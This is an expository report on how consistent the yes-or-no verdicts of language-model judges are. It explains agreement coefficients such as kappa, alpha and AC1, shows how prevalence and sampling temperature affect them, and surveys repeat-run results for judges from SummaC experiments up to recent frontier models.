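# Inconsistent yes-or-no verdicts from language-model judges, and how far prompting corrects them

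## Yes-or-no judging by language models, and how agreement is measured

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) that evaluates a text, usually one written by another model. Developers and researchers use LLM judges to test chatbots, summarizers and question-answering systems because human raters are slow and expensive, and older automatic measures handle free text badly. Those measures mostly count the words an answer shares with a reference answer, so they give lower scores to correct answers that are worded differently. The use of LLM judges is now routine, and *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) points to hundreds of documented deployments in production.

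Many of these judges return a binary verdict (yes or no, pass or fail, consistent or inconsistent). The same judge can pass a text on one run and fail it on the next, and two judges can disagree about the same text. How serious this is depends on the model, the criterion and the settings. It also depends on how agreement is measured, because two sets of verdicts that match on 90% of items may show good agreement or no more agreement than expected by chance.

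### What goes into a judge, and what comes out

*Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) gives a typical item from SummaC, a benchmark (a public test set with known labels) of machine-written summaries. The article is about Migaloo, an all-white humpback whale sighted off New South Wales as it travels up Australia's east coast. According to the summary, a humpback whale from the Australian coast has been captured off the Western Isles. The article doesn't mention a capture or the Western Isles, and the item is labelled 1, for inconsistent.

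Haldar and Hockenmaier presented each such item to the judge in a fixed template. It opens with the task, which is to check the summary for factual inconsistencies against the source document. It then lists five kinds of inconsistency: invented information, contradictions, wrong names or places, missing key points, and errors of time or sequence. The template calls for a single number as output, 0 for a consistent summary and 1 for an inconsistent one, with no degree of confidence. It ends with the full article and the summary. Other studies may use 1 for a pass, so anyone comparing results has to check how each study codes its verdicts.

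The judge's input varies by task. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) gave each judge a trivia question, the accepted answers and a model's response, and required a one-word verdict, "correct" or "incorrect".

Language-model judges also commonly give scores or pairwise verdicts, and results for one format may not hold for another. For a score, a judge might rate a summary from 1 to 5 for coherence or fluency. For a pairwise verdict, it picks the better of two responses, sometimes with a tie allowed. A pairwise verdict without ties has only two possible values, like a binary verdict on one response, but it also depends on the other response and can depend on which response the judge reads first.

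Binary verdicts suit questions that seem to have a right answer. Factual consistency is the classic example, and the survey *From Generation to Judgment* (2024) lists many projects that use LLM judges to check whether generated sentences are faithful to a source. Safety is another example. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations...* (2026) had three judge models rate replies to users who show signs of psychosis, against criteria such as "Embellishes" and "No Referral". Rubrics produce many binary verdicts because they break one broad judgment into small items. In *Reading Between The Lines* (2026), a study of legal simulation, an automated judge filled in a rubric that included binary fields.

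### Agreement with itself, with other judges and with people

Self-agreement is how often a judge repeats its verdict on an item when the prompt and settings stay the same. Researchers in essay grading and clinical diagnostics have long measured it in human raters and call it intra-rater reliability. Inter-judge agreement is how often different judge models give the same verdict on the same item. Human agreement is how often a judge's verdicts match those of human raters.

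A judge with perfect self-agreement can still have poor human agreement. Suppose a judge uses the template above on ten summaries, and human annotators find two of them inconsistent because they contradict the article. The judge flags those two and four others that contradict nothing but leave out a key point, because the template lists missing key points as an inconsistency. If it does this on every run, its self-agreement is ten out of ten but its human agreement is six out of ten, and running it again will never reveal the problem. *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?* (Schroeder and Wood-Doughty, 2024) makes the general point that a model can be consistently wrong and still be reliable, because its judgments are stable.

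Norman and colleagues found that pairwise judges can be stable across repeated runs and still be biased. They tested 16 models for stability and for position bias, the tendency to favour a response because of its place in the prompt. The two most biased models, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored at least 0.95 for stability, on a scale where 1 is perfect. A judge that always picked the response listed first would score perfectly on stability.

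A judge that often contradicts itself cannot agree closely with human labels. When two runs give opposite binary verdicts on an item, exactly one of them can match the human label. If two runs differ on 20% of items, then at least 10% of their combined verdicts must disagree with the human labels, whatever those labels are. High self-agreement removes this limit but does not guarantee that the verdicts match the labels.

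Agreement between judges is distinct from their agreement with humans. In the psychosis study, the three judges' agreement with the human consensus ranged from 0.56 to 0.75 on Cohen's kappa (defined below), where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. Their agreement with one another ranged from 0.51 to 0.70. The two judges that agreed least with each other were Gemini, which came closest to the humans, and Kimi, which came least close. Two judges could also agree closely because they share a mistake.

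When each judge is run only once, measured disagreement between judges also includes each judge's own variation from run to run. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty had three LLM judges pick the best of five responses 100 times, changing only the random seed. The share of agreement among the three judges ranged from 0.167 to 1.00 across repetitions, with a median of 0.433. A single run could have produced any of these figures. The same problem affects yes-or-no questions, though these figures do not carry over to them because the task had five options.

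Papers in this literature use "self-consistency" and "reliability" to mean different things. Norman and colleagues use "self-consistency" for how often individual runs match the majority verdict on an item. More often it means the method of sampling several answers from a model and keeping the most common. Because the method may raise accuracy even in a model whose runs often disagree, this report calls the property self-agreement and the method self-consistency voting. "Reliability" has even more meanings. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty found papers that use it for agreement with humans, accuracy against known answers, or similarity of meaning between outputs, and papers that don't define it. In *From Generation to Judgment*, the heading "Reliability" covers the faithfulness of the text under judgment, which is a property of the text, not the judge.

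### Percent agreement, kappa and alpha

The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of items on which two sets of verdicts match. Papers also call it raw agreement, observed agreement or exact match. The two sets may come from two runs of one judge, from two judges, or from a judge and a person.

Raw agreement can be high by chance alone. Suppose two raters ignore the summaries and each answer "consistent" at random 95% of the time. Both will say "consistent" on 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of items and "inconsistent" on 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%, so they will agree on 90.5%. If they instead gave each answer half the time, they would agree on 50%. Haldar and Hockenmaier use this case to argue that raw agreement is not comparable between studies, because the share due to chance depends on how the labels are split.

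Chance-corrected coefficients subtract that share. The best known is Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen published in 1960:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement depends on how often each rater uses each label. If one rater says "consistent" on a share p of the items and the other on a share q, the expected agreement is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). Kappa is 1 when the raters always agree, 0 when they agree as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often.

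If a judge labels the same 100 summaries twice, with 95 "consistent" verdicts in each run and matching verdicts on 90 summaries, the observed agreement is 0.90 and the expected agreement is 0.905. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about −0.05. If each run instead has 50 "consistent" and 50 "inconsistent" verdicts, still with 90 matches, the expected agreement falls to 0.50 and kappa rises to 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80.

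Krippendorff's alpha does the same job by counting disagreements. In the general form that Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, gives:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

For two labels, a pair of verdicts on one item counts as 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. The observed disagreement is the average of this count. The expected disagreement is the average one would get after pooling all the verdicts and dealing them out again at random, and for a share p of "consistent" verdicts in the pool it is 2p(1 − p). In the lopsided example the pool holds 190 verdicts of "consistent" and 10 of "inconsistent", so the expected disagreement is 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095. The observed disagreement is 0.10, and alpha is about −0.05, the same as kappa. (Krippendorff's full formula adds a small correction for sample size, which does not change the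 rounded result.)

Alpha works with any number of raters and tolerates missing verdicts, so it suits a judge run three or more times. Haldar and Hockenmaier use it for that reason in their repeated runs on SummaC. When one of three runs gives a different verdict on an item, two of the three pairs of runs disagree. If this happens on 15% of the items, and yes and no verdicts are equally common overall, the observed disagreement is 0.15 × 2/3 = 0.10 and the expected disagreement is 0.50. Alpha is then 0.80, even though the verdict changes between runs on about one item in seven.

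Kappa and alpha differ when one rater is more lenient than the other. Kappa estimates chance agreement from each rater's own rate of yes verdicts, while alpha and an older coefficient, Scott's pi, pool the two raters' rates. In an example from *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014), two raters agree on 60 of 100 items, although one says yes 30 times and the other 60 times. Their kappa is 0.26. When both say yes 60 times and still agree on 60 items, kappa is only 0.17, so it is higher for the raters with different standards. Pooling lowers the mismatched pair's score to 0.19. Thakur and colleagues switched from kappa to Scott's pi for this reason, arguing that an evaluation of judges should detect differences in leniency. The choice makes little difference between two runs of one judge, because their overall rates of yes are usually similar, but it can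 matter a good deal when comparing a judge with a person.

Correcting for chance agreement can make a judge look less reliable. In Thakur and colleagues' trivia test, Llama-3 8B agreed with human raters well over 80% of the time, yet its Scott's pi was 0.59. Some judges with more than 90% agreement still gave the tested models overall scores more than 10 points away from the human scores.

The gap between raw agreement and kappa may not come only from the correction for chance, though. Norman and colleagues report an exact match of 0.849 and a kappa of 0.511 for Gemini 3.1 Pro on MT-Bench, a benchmark of pairwise comparisons. Part of that gap probably arises because exact match there excludes the comparisons that humans called a tie, while kappa seems to include them. RewardBench has no ties, and Norman and colleagues randomized the order of its responses so that each position was equally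 likely to hold the better one. There the same judge had an exact match of 0.956 and a kappa of 0.898, which is about the gap expected from correcting for chance when two labels are used equally often.

### When one label dominates

In the lopsided example, a judge repeats its verdict on nine items in ten and gets a kappa below zero. Many statisticians regard this as a defect of kappa. Shankar and Bangdiwala trace the complaint to two 1990 papers by Feinstein and Cicchetti, who called it a paradox that high agreement can yield a low kappa. Di Eugenio and Glass (2004) warned language researchers in *The Kappa Statistic* that their field had largely neglected the problem. The problem depends on prevalence, the share of items that receive a given label. In the table below, percent agreement stays at 90% and only prevalence changes. The table also includes PABAK and AC1, two coefficients that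 statisticians have proposed as remedies.

| Both runs say "consistent" | Runs differ | Both runs say "inconsistent" | Expected agreement (kappa) | Kappa | PABAK | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 10 | 45 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 85 | 10 | 5 | 0.82 | 0.44 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| 90 | 10 | 0 | 0.905 | −0.05 | 0.80 | 0.89 |

*ContextAdapt* (2026) provides an example of this effect. The judges GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agreed on 90.8% of verdicts about whether an outcome was correct, with a kappa of 0.453. On a second dataset, they agreed on only 83.7%, but kappa was higher, at 0.491. Solving the kappa formula for the agreement expected by chance gives about 83% on the first dataset and 68% on the second.

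Judges that match on almost every item can still have an alpha near zero. This is a particular problem in safety evaluation, where nearly every item often gets the same answer. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) therefore reports raw agreement alongside alpha and kappa.

Prevalence-adjusted and bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK) sets the expected agreement for two labels at one half, regardless of how often the raters use each label. It therefore equals 2 × observed agreement − 1, which only rescales percent agreement.

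The statistician Kilem Gwet's AC1 keeps the form of kappa but replaces the expected agreement with 2p(1 − p), where p is the average share of one label. The rationale is that chance agreement should never exceed one half, which is the maximum of 2p(1 − p). When both raters use that label at the same rate, this expression is also the probability that they would disagree if they assigned labels at random at that rate. As one label becomes dominant, kappa's expected agreement rises towards 1 and AC1's falls towards 0. In the bottom row of the table, the values are 0.905 for kappa and 0.095 for AC1.

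Some researchers who work with language-model judges now use alternatives to kappa. *Query-Document Dense Vectors for LLM Relevance Judgment Bias Analysis* (2026) grouped GPT-4o's verdicts on search results by topic and found that kappa fell towards zero in groups where nearly all documents had the same label, while AC1 did not. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, reported PABAK and AC1 instead of kappa when they checked their test items with human annotators.

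The case for using AC1 or PABAK instead of kappa is weaker than it looks. In the bottom row of the table, each run flags five summaries, but no summary is flagged by both. If the judge is meant to find inconsistent summaries, its two runs don't agree on any of them, and a kappa near zero describes that correctly. Agreement is better in the middle row, where both runs flag the same five summaries and ten others are flagged by only one run. Yet the AC1 scores for the two rows are almost the same, and the PABAK scores are identical.

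Published data show the same thing. In *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017) had three evaluators classify 57 clinical trials by whether they randomized individuals or whole communities. Kappa was 0.04 and AC1 was 0.88, and the paper concludes that AC1 might always be the right choice. But the evaluators found four, zero and six community trials, and the published agreement figures imply that only one trial got that label from two of them. They agreed that most trials randomize individuals but hardly agreed on which ones did not. Zhao and colleagues' data are similar. Their annotators agreed on 184 of 200 pairs of answers (92%), for an AC1 of 0.918, and 183 of those agreements were on the label "equivalent".

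Percent agreement, PABAK and AC1 can all be high for a judge that never detects an unsafe reply. If 95 of 100 replies are safe by the human label and the judge answers "safe" to all 100, percent agreement is 0.95, PABAK is 0.90 and AC1 is about 0.95, while kappa is 0.

Cicchetti and Feinstein's remedy was to report agreement separately for each label, which seems the most informative option for binary verdicts. For "inconsistent", agreement is the share of all such verdicts, pooled from both runs, that the other run matched. That share is 0.90 in the top row of the table, 0.50 in the middle and 0 at the bottom. The share for "consistent" stays between 0.90 and 0.95 throughout.

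*Balanced Accuracy* (2025) argues against using agreement coefficients to choose a judge when trustworthy labels exist, because they measure consistency between two annotators rather than accuracy against the truth. The paper recommends balanced accuracy, the mean of a judge's accuracy on truly positive items and its accuracy on truly negative ones. The always-"safe" judge scores 0.50 on this measure, the same as random guessing. A judge that is right on 95% of unsafe replies and 95% of safe ones has a balanced accuracy of 0.95 at any prevalence. Its kappa against the true labels, however, is 0.90 when half the replies are unsafe and about 0.26 when 1% are. This supports the paper's argument, since the judge is equally accurate on each class in both cases. Yet at 1% prevalence about five in six of its alarms are false, which matters to a user who has to read them and which balanced accuracy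 does not show. Balanced accuracy is also unsuitable for measuring self-agreement, which compares two runs of the same judge without treating either as the truth.

### The 0.8 threshold

Haldar and Hockenmaier describe 0.8 as the commonly accepted threshold of good agreement, and many papers on LLM judges use it. The convention comes from content analysis, the systematic coding of texts by trained readers, where Krippendorff observed in 1980 that correlations between coded variables tended to lose significance when alpha fell below 0.8. Computational linguists later adopted the threshold and applied it to kappa as well. Social scientists commonly accept values between 0.667 and 0.8 for tentative conclusions, and choose the threshold according to how serious the consequences of a mistake would be.

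Another scale, from the statisticians Landis and Koch, labels kappas from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and higher ones "almost perfect". *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch acknowledged their bands were arbitrary. *Reading Between The Lines* counts a PABAK of 0.70 or more as strong agreement between judge and human. For a binary field, a PABAK of 0.70 means 85% raw agreement. A judge can reach that by giving every item the same answer, if 85% of the human labels are that answer.

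A threshold for one agreement coefficient does not transfer to another. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against reading AC1 values on Landis and Koch's scale, since AC1 and kappa are not comparable. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability*, one pair of clinicians' diagnoses of a personality disorder gave a kappa of 0.565 ("moderate") and an AC1 of 0.757 ("substantial"). An agreement figure for a binary judge is hard to interpret without knowing which coefficient was used and how often each label occurred.

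## When the same judge contradicts itself on the same item

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities. If "yes" has a 70% chance of being the next token and "no" has 30%, the judge will answer "no" in about three runs out of ten, even though the prompt and the text being judged stay the same.

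Temperature sets how strongly the draw favours the likeliest token. As Lau explains in *Same Input, Different Scores* (2026), the software divides the raw scores by the temperature before it applies softmax. If "yes" and "no" are the only candidates and the raw score of "yes" is higher by d, then at temperature T:

probability of "yes" = 1 / (1 + exp(−d / T))

If the logit for "yes" is 1 higher than the logit for "no", the probability of "yes" is 0.73 at temperature 1, 0.84 at temperature 0.6 and 0.99 at temperature 0.2. This probability approaches 1 as the temperature approaches zero, so in theory a judge at temperature zero should always give the same verdict. But most of the five models that Lau tested still gave varying scores at that setting.

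A second setting, top-p, discards unlikely tokens before the draw. With top-p at 0.9, the software keeps only the most likely tokens, adding them in order until their combined probability reaches 0.9. If "yes" alone has a probability above 0.9, the software discards "no" and the verdict never changes.

When a judge writes out its reasoning before the verdict, the randomness begins in the reasoning. Each sampled token becomes part of the input for the next one, so two runs that differ by a word in the first sentence can end up checking different things. By the end of each run, the judge may give one verdict a probability close to 1, yet the two verdicts can be opposite. In *RubricCraft* (2026), for example, a judge graded 242 spreadsheet tasks three times each, from files that lacked the stored results of their formulas. It detected the missing values in both high-scoring and low-scoring runs.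 In some runs it then worked out the formulas, and in others it read outdated values from elsewhere in its input. Its pass/fail verdict changed between runs on 14.5–16.5% of the outputs, depending on the rubric.

### The yes-probability

The yes-probability p, the chance that the judge answers yes on an item in a single run, captures all of this randomness. If the judge answers without reasoning first, anyone with access to the token probabilities can read p directly. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) did this in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, where they asked judges whether a response was good and used the probability of "yes" as a score. If the judge reasons first, p is an average over all the reasoning it might have written, and the practical estimate is the share of yes answers over many runs.

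Two runs agree if both say yes, which has probability p × p, or if both say no, which has probability (1 − p) × (1 − p). Therefore:

chance that two runs agree = p² + (1 − p)²

chance that two runs differ = 2p(1 − p)

The table shows that the chance of all runs agreeing falls quickly as the number of runs grows. An item with a yes-probability of 0.1 has the same chance of agreement as one at 0.9, with the verdicts swapped.

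| Yes-probability | Two runs agree | Three runs all agree | Five runs all agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50% | 25% | 6% |
| 0.80 | 68% | 52% | 33% |
| 0.90 | 82% | 73% | 59% |
| 0.99 | 98% | 97% | 95% |

Some papers report agreement between pairs of runs, and others report the share of items on which every run agreed, so their figures aren't directly comparable. A judge with a 90% chance of giving its usual verdict on each item would score 82% on the first measure and 59% on the second over five runs.

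### What alpha measures in repeated runs

The same model gives a simple expression for Krippendorff's alpha across a whole test set. Suppose each item has its own yes-probability, and the runs are independent of one another. Write p̄ for the average of p over all items. The observed disagreement is the average of 2p(1 − p). The expected disagreement is 2p̄(1 − p̄). The factors of 2 cancel:

alpha = 1 − [average of p(1 − p)] / [p̄(1 − p̄)]

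The variance of p is the average of p² minus p̄², so the average of p(1 − p) equals p̄(1 − p̄) minus the variance. Substituting this gives:

alpha = variance of p across items / [p̄(1 − p̄)]

The denominator is the largest variance p could have for a given average, which occurs only when p is exactly 0 or 1 for every item. Alpha is therefore the judge's actual variance in p as a fraction of that maximum.

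If a judge has a yes-probability of 0.9 on half the items and 0.1 on the other half, the average is 0.5 and every item lies 0.4 from it. The variance is therefore 0.16, and alpha is 0.16 / 0.25 = 0.64. If the two probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2 instead, the variance is 0.09 and alpha is 0.36. The first judge gives its usual verdict on an item nine times in ten and the second does so four times in five, but both alphas fall well short of the customary threshold of 0.8. To reach it in this symmetrical case, a judge would need yes-probabilities of about 0.95 and 0.05.

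Very different judges can have the same alpha. A judge that is slightly unsure about every item can have an alpha of 0.80, and so can one that always gives the same verdict on 80% of items, half of them yes and half no, and answers at random on the other 20%. Ten runs on each item would distinguish them, because the first judge would be unanimous on about 58% of items and the second on about 80%. This matters because a user can find twenty doubtful items in a hundred and send them to a person, but cannot do much about a small doubt on every item.

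A fix therefore raises self-agreement only if it moves the judge's yes-probabilities, on average, towards 0 or 1. Making the judge more lenient or better informed doesn't help unless it does this. Raising alpha also requires that the items not all move to the same end. A change that gave every item a yes-probability of 0.95 would raise the agreement between two runs to 90.5%, but it would reduce alpha to zero, because the judge would no longer distinguish one item from another. Neither measure depends on which verdict is correct.

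### Three judges on SummaC

Haldar and Hockenmaier used SummaC to measure alpha for a binary task with three judges. Laban and colleagues published the benchmark in 2022, merging six older datasets. The six test sets contain 5,212 summaries, from CoGenSumm (400), XSumFaith (1,250), Polytope (634), FactCC (503), SummEval (850) and FRANK (1,575).

The judges were Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and a "distilled" DeepSeek-R1, a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained on the output of its larger reasoning model. All three have open weights, and Haldar and Hockenmaier ran them on their own server, so no provider could have changed a model between runs. Each model used the template described earlier to judge every summary three times, with the prompt and settings unchanged. The temperature was 0.6 for all three. Top-p was 0.9 for Llama and DeepSeek and 0.95 for Qwen, in line with the recommended defaults.

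Alpha was 0.33 for Llama, 0.63 for DeepSeek and 0.79 for Qwen. The same alpha can imply different rates of disagreement, depending on how evenly a judge split its verdicts between the two labels, so the table gives the rate for an even split and for a lopsided one.

| Judge | Alpha over three runs | Two runs differ, if verdicts split 50/50 | Two runs differ, if verdicts split 90/10 |
|---|---|---|---|
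| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 34% | 12% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.63 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.79 | 11% | 4% |

If verdicts split evenly between yes and no, Llama is close to the judge with yes-probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and DeepSeek is close to the one with 0.9 and 0.1. Llama's result is poor whether its verdicts split evenly or 90/10. An item produces the most disagreement when its yes-probability is 0.5, and even then only half of all pairs of runs disagree, so the share of unsettled items must be at least twice the disagreement rate. For Llama, that is at least two-thirds of the summaries with an even split and about a quarter with a 90/10 split. The sampling settings make this more striking. If Llama wrote its verdict straight away, as the template asks, then at a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.9 it would have repeated any verdict with an original probability above roughly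 0.79 every time. The unsettled summaries would all have been ones on which it favoured one answer only moderately or not at all.

This seems at odds with Girrbach and colleagues' finding that several models, including the closely related Llama 3.3 70B, generally gave yes-probabilities close to 0 or 1 when asked whether a response was good. One possible explanation is that Llama 3.1 gave nearly all the summaries the same label, which would lower alpha even if few verdicts changed. Another is that the SummaC question is harder to settle than a general question about quality. The template may add to the difficulty because it counts missing key points as an inconsistency. Every summary leaves something out, so the judge has to decide each time which points are key.

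Haldar and Hockenmaier observe that self-agreement improves with newer and larger models. The three alphas support the claim about newer models better than the claim about size, because Llama 3.1 has more than twice as many parameters as Qwen3 32B but is much less repeatable. DeepSeek and Qwen are also reasoning models, while Llama is not. Because the three judges differ in age, size, training and reasoning, comparing them can't show which of these affects self-agreement. SummaC provides only one human judgment per summary, so we also can't compare the judges' self-agreement with that of the human annotators.

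Haldar and Hockenmaier tried up to five runs on SummaC and up to ten in their initial experiments, and found that adding runs made no significant difference. The formula predicts this, since it does not include the number of runs. Three runs provide three pairs of verdicts per item and ten runs provide forty-five, but both estimate the same average disagreement. More runs only make the estimate more precise, and with over 5,000 summaries, three runs are already accurate to within about a percentage point. (Combining the runs into a majority vote is different, because it replaces the single verdict with a new one.) However, the share of items with unanimous verdicts would fall as runs are added, so the same judge will look worse in a paper that reports unanimity over ten runs than in one that reports it over three.

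The same three judges did worse on pairwise verdicts. On MT-Bench, alpha was 0.27 for Llama, 0.51 for DeepSeek and 0.56 for Qwen, and Qwen gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61.3% of cases. On SummEval's ratings from 1 to 5, DeepSeek and Qwen had high self-agreement for coherence and factual consistency but very low for fluency, the only criterion on which Llama did best. The SummEval alphas are not strictly comparable with the SummaC ones, because they treat a small difference between ratings as less of a disagreement than a large one. Still, the drop for fluency happened with the same models, summaries and scale, which suggests that the criterion itself has a large effect.

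Other studies of pairwise and graded verdicts found varying levels of consistency. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that pairwise verdicts changed in 13.6% of repeated trials on average, and in more than 20% for 28% of the questions. Most of the judges that Norman and colleagues ran repeatedly on MT-Bench had alphas above 0.9, far higher than those Haldar and Hockenmaier found on a benchmark of the same name. Girrbach and colleagues sampled ten scores per response from 12 judges at temperature 0.7, on scales of 1 to 5 or 1 to 10. Individual scores matched the most common score for the response about 70–80% of the time for the steadiest models and 40–50% for the least steady.

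### Judges that mostly repeat themselves

Some binary judges are much more consistent than the three on SummaC. *Redirected, Not Removed* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.4-mini to judge whether responses from seven models, itself included, contained stereotypes about groups such as castes, religions and nationalities. GPT-5.4-mini then judged a random sample of 200 responses again, at temperature zero both times. The binary stereotype label was the same for 188 responses (94.0%). A second label, which sorted responses into five categories such as refusals and direct answers, was the same for 193 (96.5%).

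Most of the 12 changed labels came from long-form writing, one of the three tasks. For the other two, the judge answered a more direct question, such as whether a stereotype was present. For long-form writing, it scored the text from 1 to 4 on framing, tone, argumentation and conclusion, and an average of 3 or more counted as stereotypical. The changes clustered near that cut-off, where a small shift in one score is enough to flip the label.

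The 94% agreement is less impressive than it first appears. Running the judge at temperature zero should have prevented all 12 changes. The raw percentage also includes agreement by chance, which alpha corrects for. If half the sampled responses were stereotypical, 94% agreement would mean an alpha of about 0.88, but if 90% were, alpha would be about 0.67. The sample mixed tasks on which the tested models behaved very differently, so either value is possible.

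The contrast between 0.33 for Llama on SummaC and 94% for GPT-5.4-mini on stereotypes could also be due to the model, the criterion or the temperature, since all three differ. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) gives some idea of how much temperature matters, although it studied essay scores rather than binary verdicts. It compared repeated scores from 11 judges at temperatures of 0.7 and zero. Depending on the judge, the higher temperature accounted for 38% to 100% of the variance between repeats, and one judge became fully deterministic at zero. Self-agreement therefore depends on a judge's settings as well as the judge itself.

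### Frontier models in 2026

Few studies have measured how consistently frontier models repeat their own yes-or-no verdicts, and most of these measurements are short checks in papers about something else. They use small samples and different statistics, and none of those described here repeats the SummaC experiment. They do show that recent models can be very consistent on narrow criteria.

The most informative measurement comes from a study of coding agents. In *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*, Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 judge whether code patches, which are proposed changes to a program, satisfied each criterion in a list of specific criteria. They selected 400 patches from 100 tasks and ran the judge five times on each, with the provider's default settings and no reasoning. The five verdicts disagreed for 4.8% of the patch-criterion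 pairs.

When Gerek and colleagues repeated the test with reasoning effort set to medium, that share rose to 6.9%. This fits the idea that reasoning gives runs more chances to diverge. The study did not establish which setting was more accurate, so the rise doesn't show that reasoning made the verdicts worse. Changing the setting also shifted the average score by more than 0.10, on a scale from 0 to 1, for 107 of the 400 patches.

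Other rubric judges have done about as well. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 graded 30 answers to questions about code five times, and the average kappa between repeats was 0.983. In *Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash graded a geometry exam four times, applying 28 yes-or-no criteria to 435 students' papers. For criteria about equations, coordinates or exact values, all four runs usually agreed on 96–100% of papers. For two criteria about an open-ended proof, where the judge had to decide whether a written argument was sufficient, all four agreed on 88.3% and 91.5%. Since the model, settings and students were the same, this is fairly good evidence that a judge's yes-probabilities become less extreme when the criterion leaves more to judgment.

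Newer models can also give inconsistent verdicts. In *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), AI agents wrote follow-ups to scientific papers, and AI judges graded them. The grading included an integrity check for problems such as reported numbers that contradict the experiment logs. GPT-6-Astra and Claude-Opus-5.5 each graded the same 52 submissions four times. GPT-6-Astra gave the same pass/fail verdict on integrity in all four runs for 86.5% of submissions, while Claude-Opus-5.5 did so for only 69.2%.

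Claude was nevertheless steadier on the individual questions that made up the check. Its four answers to a question matched 92.7% of the time, against 87.6% for GPT-6-Astra. A judge can be steadier on individual questions but less steady on the overall verdict because a submission passes only if it passes every question. Suppose a submission faces ten questions, and the judge passes it on each with a probability of 0.95, independently of the others. Two runs agree on any one question 90.5% of the time. But the chance of passing all ten is 0.95^10, or about 0.60, so two runs agree on the overall verdict only 52% of the time. If the submission also has a flaw that the judge flags on every run, the overall verdict is always "fail", however much the judge's other answers change. Lee and colleagues suggest that more of GPT-6-Astra's changed answers were on submissions that already failed another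 question, while Claude's were on questions that decided the outcome.

Perfect agreement between runs can simply mean that the judge gave every item the same verdict. In the same grading data, when the verdict required both integrity and completeness, GPT-6-Astra's four runs agreed on all 52 submissions because every run failed all of them.

The next table converts these results to a common scale, the share of items on which two runs would differ. When a study reports only how often all runs agreed, the conversion gives a range, because the remaining items could have split in different ways. Five runs form ten pairs, of which four disagree if the verdicts split four to one and six disagree if they split three to two.

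| Judge and verdict | Published result | Two runs differ on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, rubric items on code questions (*SWE Atlas*) | kappa 0.983 between repeats | under 1% |
| GPT-5.4 without reasoning, criteria for code patches (Gerek and colleagues) | 4.8% not unanimous in five runs | 1.9–2.9% |
| GPT-5.4 with medium reasoning, same criteria (Gerek and colleagues) | 6.9% not unanimous in five runs | 2.8–4.1% |
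| Gemini 3.8 Flash, least stable exam criterion (*Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models*) | 88.3% unanimous in four runs | 5.9–7.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini at temperature 0, stereotype labels (Kumar and colleagues) | 94.0% identical in two runs | 6.0% |
| GPT-6-Astra, integrity of a submission (Lee and colleagues) | 86.5% unanimous in four runs | 6.7–9.0% |
| Spreadsheets without stored values (*RubricCraft*) | 14.5–16.5% changed in three runs | 9.7–11.0% |
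| Claude-Opus-5.5, integrity of a submission (Lee and colleagues) | 69.2% unanimous in four runs | 15.4–20.5% |

Most of these rates are below the 11–34% that the SummaC alphas would imply if verdicts were evenly split. However, the rates differ at least as much between tasks as between old and new models, and Claude-Opus-5.5's rate on the integrity check is in the same range as the distilled DeepSeek's on SummaC. Only *SWE Atlas* reports a figure that corrects for chance agreement. In any of the other studies, a low rate of disagreement could go with a modest alpha if nearly all the verdicts were the same.

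*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) uses a different statistic, the share of runs that match the most common judgment for their item. It repeated 200 evaluations five times with identical prompts and settings. The averages were 0.960 for Claude Opus 4.5, 0.952 for Gemini 3 Pro, 0.947 for GPT-5.2 and 0.900 for GPT-5. These numbers look high partly because even five coin tosses match their own majority 69% of the time on average. Each of the four models had only 14 to 25 items, too few to rank them.

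### Stable averages can hide unstable verdicts

Many researchers check repeatability by comparing overall scores from repeated runs. This misses most of the inconsistency, because changes from yes to no on some items offset changes from no to yes on others. If a judge said yes with probability 0.8 on some items and 0.2 on the rest, two runs on a test set the size of SummaC would differ on 32% of the items, but the overall share of yes verdicts would typically vary by only about 0.6 percentage points. In Haldar and Hockenmaier's experiment, Qwen's balanced accuracy varied by only 0.3 points between runs.

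*ListQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions whose answers are lists, shows the same pattern in scores that are not binary. An open-weight judge, GPT-OSS-120B, scored 9,045 answers from each of three models five times at temperature 0.7. The overall scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, varied by at most 0.0017, but 10–14% of the individual answers did not receive the same score in all five runs. The paper calls the metric highly reproducible, which is fair for ranking the three models, since the gaps between their overall scores were much larger than the variation.

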